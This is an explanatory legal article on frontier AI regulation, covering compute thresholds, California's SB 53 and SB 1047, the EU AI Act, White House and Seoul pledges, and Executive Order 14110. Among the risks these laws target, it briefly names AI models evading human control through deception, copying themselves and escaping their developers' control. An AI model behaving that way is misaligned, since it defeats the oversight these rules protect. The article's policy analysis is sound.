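# Legal duties of frontier AI developers: security, limits on release and use, and the extra rules for the most capable models

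## What frontier AI laws regulate and whom they bind

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most AI laws govern a particular use, such as a bank scoring loan applicants or an employer sorting job applications. A frontier law governs the company that made the underlying model and binds almost no other AI firms. The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2024. The United States Congress has not, and the federal government has instead used executive orders, export controls and pledges negotiated with the companies.

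*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "frontier model" by two tests, and New York and Illinois use much the same ones. First, the model must be a foundation model, meaning that its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output and can adapt it to many different tasks. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however large it is. Second, the developer must have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the model.

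European lawmakers instead used the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and set a lower threshold, 10^25. A model above that threshold is presumed to belong in this category, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission, the Union's executive body, may designate a model below the threshold.

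### Weights, training, internal use and deployment

A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a design for combining them. To set the weights, the developer runs text through the model, compares its prediction of each next word fragment with the real one, adjusts the weights to make the prediction a little better, and repeats this across trillions of fragments. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out in a footnote that the weights and the design together are the entire working model. Anyone who copies them can therefore run the model on rented chips without the developer's consent or oversight. Ordinary customers don't receive the weights or the design. They send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back.

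Once the weights are good enough to be useful, the developer's own staff usually start working with the model, perhaps to write code or to help build its successor. This internal use can begin long before anyone outside the company sees the model. Deployment comes when the developer makes the model available to others. Under SB 53, that means letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software, unless the access is mainly for testing.

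The stages matter because a duty that begins at deployment does not cover a model that its developer never releases. California therefore separately requires the larger frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

European law applies to models "placed on the market". In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this to include models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Developers of models in scope must manage risk throughout the model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the Union's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but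 the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is a count, like the mileage on a car, and has nothing to do with how fast the chips run. For the most common design of large language model, called "dense" because every weight takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission's guidelines give an approximation:

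C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (here, the weights), and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. The formula uses six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its guess, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

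C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That is more than nine times the European threshold but 4% below the American one, so the model's developer would have the full set of European duties, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California.

A developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples assumes chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the model above would need 50,000 chips for about 45 days.

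SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers) along with the first run, so another 1.7 trillion tokens of training with the same compute per token would use up the 4% margin and put the model over the threshold. The compute estimates are also rough. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, which gives a range of about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26 for an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25. SB 53 specifies neither an estimation method nor a margin of error.

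Which compute counts toward the total is also partly a matter of convention. Under the European guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private training texts and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety testing and failed experiments. If it trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, it may also leave out the compute used to train the large one. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. It uses the number anyway because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and can do so before training starts because they plan and allocate their chips in advance.

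The duties fall on whoever trains the model. California's law applies to a developer once it begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, but most of the duties apply only to firms with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. EU law applies to any company in the world that places its model on the EU market. A business that builds on someone else's model isn't covered by these rules unless it changes the model a great deal. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, that would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations, which hardly any customer will come near.

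### Four kinds of duty

A developer may have to disclose something, take precautions, refrain from releasing or using a model, or let outsiders check its work.

Under California's disclosure rule, a large frontier developer must publish its safety framework on its website. The framework is its written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. As a precaution, the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines that hold it.

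Developers can also have a duty to refrain from doing something. In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop supplying two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign national without a licence, as Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Illinois has enacted a law that requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

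Legislators have not favored all four equally. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compared nine state bills, codes and company commitments up to June 2026. It found that all nine involved a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce risks, and that nearly all added security measures. The nine differed on outside evaluation. Drafters in California and New York put a mandatory version in their bills and later removed it. None of the later bills that CSIS examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes the duty to be able to shut a model down completely, which California legislators had proposed in 2024.

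The kinds also overlap. SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, but a large developer violates it by failing to follow its own published framework. Publishing the framework therefore makes the company's planned precautions legally binding. How demanding they are depends heavily on what the company chose to write.

### What happens to a firm that ignores each instrument

Governments have imposed or requested these duties through five instruments. The same sentence, for example about safety testing, can mean very different things depending on which instrument it appears in.

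Statutes, the laws that legislatures pass, carry penalties for violations. In California, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to recall a model from the market. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine is €1.5 billion, far more than California's maximum for several violations.

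A code of practice explains in detail how to satisfy a statute. Under the AI Act, a company may decline to sign the code and can't be fined for that alone. It must then show the European Commission in other ways that it complies with the Act, for instance by analyzing the gaps between its own measures and the code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that signs the code and then ignores it loses the easy way to prove compliance, but any fine would be for breaking the Act.

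An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can bind a company only indirectly, by telling an agency to use a power over companies that a statute already grants. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The same section states that it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, and a developer that declines to take part breaks no law.

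Export-control orders rest on a power of that sort. The order Anthropic received was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it now needs a licence for certain exports and binds only that company. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

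Ignoring it risks the penalties that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, lists in *Penalties*: up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines per violation, as well as administrative fines and the loss of the right to export. Under the U.S. Code, the criminal penalties apply only to people who act willfully. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone, because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

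Of the five instruments, only this order threatens prison in the examples given here, yet its legal footing was unusually weak. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had consistently not treated remote access to software as an export. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, eighteen days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

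Breaking a voluntary pledge carries no legal penalty. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitment was described as "morally binding". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Londono (2026) described it as a path toward self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses the date risks embarrassment, and perhaps a harsher statute later. The one way for a pledge to become legally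 enforceable is for a large developer to copy it into the framework it publishes under SB 53, because California could then penalise the developer for breaking it.

### Why legislators single out a few developers

Frontier AI laws aim to prevent severe harms. SB 53 concerns a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" is broader and includes serious harm to fundamental rights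 and to society as a whole.

Legislators then assume that only the most advanced models could do such things, and that few firms can build them. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of those models. In the worked example, a company training a model just under the American threshold must pay for the use of tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks, plus the staff and failed experiments that the count leaves out.

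The remaining reason is to spare other developers these duties. California's legislature declared in the findings of SB 53 that it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." A start-up with a modest model does not have to produce a framework or file reports. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation. It told California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes where the thresholds no longer identify the developers at the frontier.

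## 2023 to early 2024: company pledges and the first federal reporting order

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his. He suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some level of sophistication. He also said developers should test their models before release, use outside testers as well as their own, and publish the results (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He proposed a new American or global agency to regulate AI (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023).

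A developer can register a model by telling the government that it exists and then carry on working, but under a licensing system it has to wait for permission, which the government may refuse.

Sceptics doubted Altman's motives. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) argued that technology executives had learned to campaign for the regulation they preferred instead of openly opposing regulation, and that Altman was doing the same. This suspicion is stronger for licences than for most rules, because a company that already has a licence benefits while its rivals wait for theirs. But GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to concentrate on the few firms able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. That would have spared most start-ups, though not one trying to catch up with OpenAI.

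A licensing agency would also have needed a test that applicants had to pass. Five months after the hearing, the White House was still instructing federal scientists to write guidelines for testing such models.

Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, and Congress didn't write any. When Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow down American AI, according to Fortune (2025).

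### Eight promises to the White House

With no statute expected, the White House asked companies for pledges. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight pledges in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous flaws, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. They said they would develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

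The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then released. For the September group, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model, so even a firm far behind the leaders took on duties for its next model. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no items, which used the original wording of the promises. A company got a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

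Companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights, which had three items: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The average score was 17%, or about 8 of a possible 48 points, and eleven companies scored zero.

Despite these scores, the eleven companies may have guarded their weights. The signatories had not promised to publish their security arrangements, and there are good reasons to keep some details private. Wang and colleagues also point out that the promise was a poor fit for some signatories, which largely do not develop models. The White House had not set up a way to check compliance, so outsiders could not tell which companies protected their weights well. The promise also did not specify how much protection was required, which RAND, a research organisation, later tried to define with a scale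 of security levels. The audits in the White House pledge of September 2026 are an attempt to provide the missing checks.

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), the first binding federal instrument aimed at frontier developers. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

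That term covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. The definition covers such models even if their developers add safeguards that block dangerous answers.

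Biden also set provisional reporting thresholds, to apply until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The reports had to cover three subjects:

- **Training.** The company had to describe its current and planned training, and the physical and digital protections around it.
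- **Weights.** It had to state who owned and held the model weights, and what it had done to protect them.
- **Test results.** It had to hand over its red-team results and describe what it had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, the company had to report any tests it had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

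Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too, even if they trained no models themselves. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, which takes about 101,000 of the chips in the European Commission's example. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, so the government would have learned where someone could train a reportable model that quickly. Biden also told the department to propose rules, under separate emergency powers, that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

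None of this required a developer to make a model safer. A company with poor security could comply by reporting it. Until NIST issued its guidance, a company that had run no red-team tests had no results to report. Developers could also release a model without waiting for the government to reply.

The limits of presidential power explain much of this. Biden needed an existing statute and chose the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep industry supplying the country's defence. The Act lets the government demand information from companies about what they make and hold, but it does not set up a licence for releasing software. Even his use of it was open to challenge. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that parts of Biden's order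 exceeded his authority. A ban on releasing dangerous models would have needed a much bolder reading of the Act.

### What later laws kept

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If the Commerce Department met its original deadline, the reporting duty had lasted just under a year. Trump left in place the companies' 2023 pledges, which were separate from the order.

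The compute threshold in Biden's order has long outlasted the order itself. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in state bills, such as California's, to it. The dangers in the order's definition are also similar to those in SB 53, and most later bills, like the order, address the protection of model weights.

Biden's order called for reports to the federal government, whereas California requires developers to publish their frameworks. California and New York did not keep the duty on cluster owners, and their laws bind only model developers. SB 53 also has no lower compute threshold for biological models, so it does not cover a specialised model trained only on DNA, however much compute its developer used.

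Some of the tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service, but developers can decline to take part.

### The Seoul pledge

On 21 May 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The British and South Korean governments secured these commitments, which went further than reporting. The first signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

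Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text of the commitments is reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under these commitments, each company first assesses a model's risks, including before deployment. It decides in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable and explains how it chose that threshold. It then says which safeguards would keep the risk below the threshold and what it will do if they fail. If no safeguards can do so, the signatories commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

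This threshold is based on danger, while the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order is based only on the size of the training run. Meta's framework, for example, lists the fully automated break-in of a well-protected corporate network as one catastrophic outcome. A model could reach such a threshold with less compute than its predecessor, or stay well below it despite using far more.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already described companies setting risk thresholds in advance and committing to specific safeguards at each one. The Seoul commitments added a common promise to stop. But each company sets its own threshold, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and the text contains no penalty.

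Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the pledge but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep such pledges. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers had agreed to let the British government test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to do so.

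### How well companies kept it

Whether a signatory has published a framework is the easiest part of the pledge to check. Twelve of the twenty have done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise found that eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework as of November 2025.

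In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks that exist. They rated each from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

Nuclear power is a high standard for such a young industry, so the low marks are not very surprising. A fairer benchmark may be what the companies have shown they can do. A company that combined the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would have scored 51%.

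Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition, so nobody outside the company can tell when its Seoul pledge to stop applies. However, Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the documents commit a company to, so a firm with good practices and a vague framework would score badly. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

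The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public material and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas against 37 indicators, weighting each indicator as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. One area was safety frameworks, which the Seoul signatories had promised to produce.

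| Company | Signed Seoul pledge | Published framework | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | D | F |
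| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | – | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | – | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | – | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | – | F | F |

The two assessments broadly agree, but they aren't independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the framework grades. The institute has also long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the overall grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

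The graders' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic had replaced its commitment with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, so a developer that releases a model above its own threshold because a rival has done so would break the pledge. But the text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a company that raises its threshold first can release the same model without breaking the pledge. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. They also describe how xAI set specific capability thresholds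 in a draft framework and then, in July 2025, released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber tests. The final framework, published the following month, omitted those thresholds.

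## 2024: California's SB 1047 and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models

Under the Seoul pledge, each company makes its own decision about how much risk is acceptable. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have let a court overrule that decision. It would have barred the developer of a very large model from selling it, publishing it or putting it to use if the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a comparable disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but both SB 53 and New York's later law developed from it.

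Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. He did not want the licensing system that Altman had recommended to the US Senate, and called that approach "overly invasive" in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to the Democratic congresswoman Zoe Lofgren. His bill did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

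### Which models, and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would calculate that cost using average cloud prices at the start of training.

At the chip speeds in the European Commission's example, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, so a run of that size costs more than $100 million only if a chip rents for more than about $1.78 an hour. Legislators added the $100 million test because smaller companies would otherwise cross the computing threshold as computing got cheaper, according to *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank. As a side effect, a rival could train an equally capable model a year or two later, when chips rent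 for less, and have no duties under the bill.

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, became a developer if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise they had no duties, and the original developer stayed responsible for most modified copies, which the bill called derivatives. But the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out a copy that someone fine-tuned for a few dollars to remove the safeguards. A court might well have closed this gap, since the bill also covered harm that the original model had "materially enabled".

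The bill dealt only with "critical harms":

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if the model carries it out or gives precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
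- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

### Duties before, during and after release

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer could choose how to build this capability, but had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model.

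The bill also required the developer to have a written safety and security protocol, its name for a safety framework. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. It also had to describe how the developer would test the model, including versions modified by others, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy on its website, and the state's attorney general could request the full version.

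Before using the model for real work or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards and make the model's actions traceable to it. An early draft had required the developer to specify its tests before training. Wiener moved that requirement to the later stage because testing is iterative, as Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

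The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and every year after that. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, though it did not have to take the auditor's advice.

The bill required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. An incident counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. It could be theft or escape of the weights, a critical failure of the controls, unauthorised use of the model to cause such a harm, or the model acting on its own without a user asking it to.

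Operators of computing clusters above the size set in Biden's order had to check their customers. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was and how they paid, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to switch off the machines. It had to keep these records for seven years.

### What "unreasonable" would have meant in court

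Under SB 1047, a developer could not release a covered model for commercial or public use if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also could not use such a model for anything except training it, reasonably evaluating it, or complying with the law.

That last part restricts even the developer's internal use. A developer could keep a dangerous model and continue studying it, but its engineers could not use it to write software. The developer apparently could not use the model to help build a successor either, because the exception covers only training and evaluating the same model.

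The legislature did not define "unreasonable risk". The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains it as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. This is circular, but American courts have long applied the same idea in negligence cases. In a well-known 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Judges treat this formula as a guide rather than a required calculation, and SB 1047 did not mention it.

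The bill listed four things that bear on whether a developer took "reasonable care": how good its protocol was, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. None was conclusive. The ban itself, however, does not mention care. On a strict reading, a company could test its model diligently, miss a danger nobody could have foreseen, and still break the law by releasing it. I doubt a court would have read it that way.

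According to Calvin, Wiener had replaced the earlier "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care" because developers cannot foresee every harm, and such a strict reading of the ban would have defeated the purpose of that change.

The developer would have been the first to decide whether a model was too risky to release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime and would prohibit use "only in extreme cases". The attorney general might have learned the outcome of the developer's risk assessment only from the statement of compliance, up to 30 days after release. Unless a whistleblower or an auditor had raised concerns sooner, any dispute over the risk would have started after the model was in use.

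Accounts differ on when the attorney general could then have gone to court. Brookings wrote that a critical harm had to be imminent or have already happened. The final text sets roughly that condition for fines, but not for injunctions, which are court orders to stop or change something. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) also read the bill as allowing injunctions before any harm. Injunctions would have been hard to get, since, as Calvin noted, California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

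Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages.

### One release, step by step

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations while chips rent for $2 an hour. The computing costs about $225 million, so the bill covers the model.

The company then asks 40 people with modest computing skills to break into a replica of a power grid's control system. Half may use only a search engine, and one of the 20 succeeds. The other half use the new model with its safeguards switched off, and ten succeed. A real attack like this could easily do $500 million of damage, so it would be a critical harm. The exclusion for public information doesn't help the company, because people with ordinary sources mostly failed. Even if a rival's covered model already gave out the same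 instructions, the exclusion wouldn't apply, since it counts only sources other than covered models. The company could still argue that its release didn't cause the harm, because the attacker would have succeeded anyway with the rival's model.

Some invented figures illustrate Hand's formula. Without safeguards, the chance of a $500 million attack is 2% a year, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. Filters and account monitoring cost $3 million a year and reduce the chance to 0.1%, which lowers the expected loss to $0.5 million. Leaving them out would be unreasonable, because the company would save $3 million but add $9.5 million to other people's expected losses. With them in place, a court would probably have accepted a release through the company's own servers.

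Publishing the weights is a harder case. According to Brookings, determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The expected loss therefore returns to about $10 million a year, and no injunction can recall the copies. A court would have had to weigh this risk against the benefits of open release, and the bill gave no guidance on how. The case could have gone either way. If an attack followed and the company lost, the fine for a first violation would be at most $22.5 million, but the damages could be many times that.

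The 2% figure is the weak point, because nobody in 2024 had a reliable way to estimate such a number, and a court would have had to rule without one.

### The case for the bill and the case against

Wiener mainly argued that the large developers had already promised to do most of this. His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter to two of the bill's fiercest critics in the start-up world, warned that voluntary commitments may change when a company gets new leaders or competitors. The leading developers later retreated from their promises to pause, which confirmed his warning.

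*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, reports that Yoshua Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Bengio liked that companies would write their own protocols instead of following a fixed set of tests. After legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, the company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It pointed out that nothing then stopped companies from misleading the public about their safety protocols or test results. It also thought AI might allow serious misuse within one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

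Others found the final version too weak. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, argued that developers should also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm from the inherent dangers of their systems even if they had been careful. Brookings judged that the August amendments, which left less room for enforcement before harm occurred, had significantly reduced the bill's protection.

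Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. They wanted the law to address harmful uses of models rather than their development, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks. Wiener answered that he would welcome a strong federal law that displaced his own, but that passing one would be "an uphill fight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

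Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, argued that the science of testing models was too immature to support such a restrictive law, and that the government would do better to control the physical tools people need to build weapons. Wiener had already replied to Lofgren that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never legislate. His reply is fair for the duties to test and publish, but weaker for the ban, because a court would have had to rule on a model's risk, which tests could not yet measure.

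*Red Teaming AI Legislation*, a commentary on the bill, compares the bill's terms "reasonable" and "material" with the wording of the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It similarly warns that enforcement of such general principles can go wrong.

### Small firms and open weights

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that the bill would apply to start-ups because many had raised well over $100 million and the training compute of AI models was growing about fourfold a year. The firm also counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

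The count is not relevant, because that figure applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and Wiener said that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26. Raising $100 million is also different from spending it on one training run. World Labs, the start-up of the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), and would have had to spend more than 40% of that on computing for a single model before the bill applied. Andreessen Horowitz had a point about fine-tuning, because the bill set no minimum cost for it at the time of the firm's letter. Wiener added the $10 million minimum two weeks later.

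Li opposed the bill mainly to protect open models. She argued that nobody would build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out that the July text required a shutdown switch for every covered model, whether or not the developer still controlled it. The August amendments limited the requirement to models the developer still controlled. A start-up running its own copy of published weights would therefore not have lost access in a shutdown, though one that used a model through the developer's servers still could have.

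The bill's threat to open models came from its release ban, and Wiener overstated his case when he said the bill did nothing to stifle them. A company that publishes weights cannot monitor users, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, so it has far fewer ways to reduce a risk to a reasonable level. Brookings acknowledged that a jury could find the open release of a dangerous model careless, but noted that a jury might already be able to do so under ordinary negligence law.

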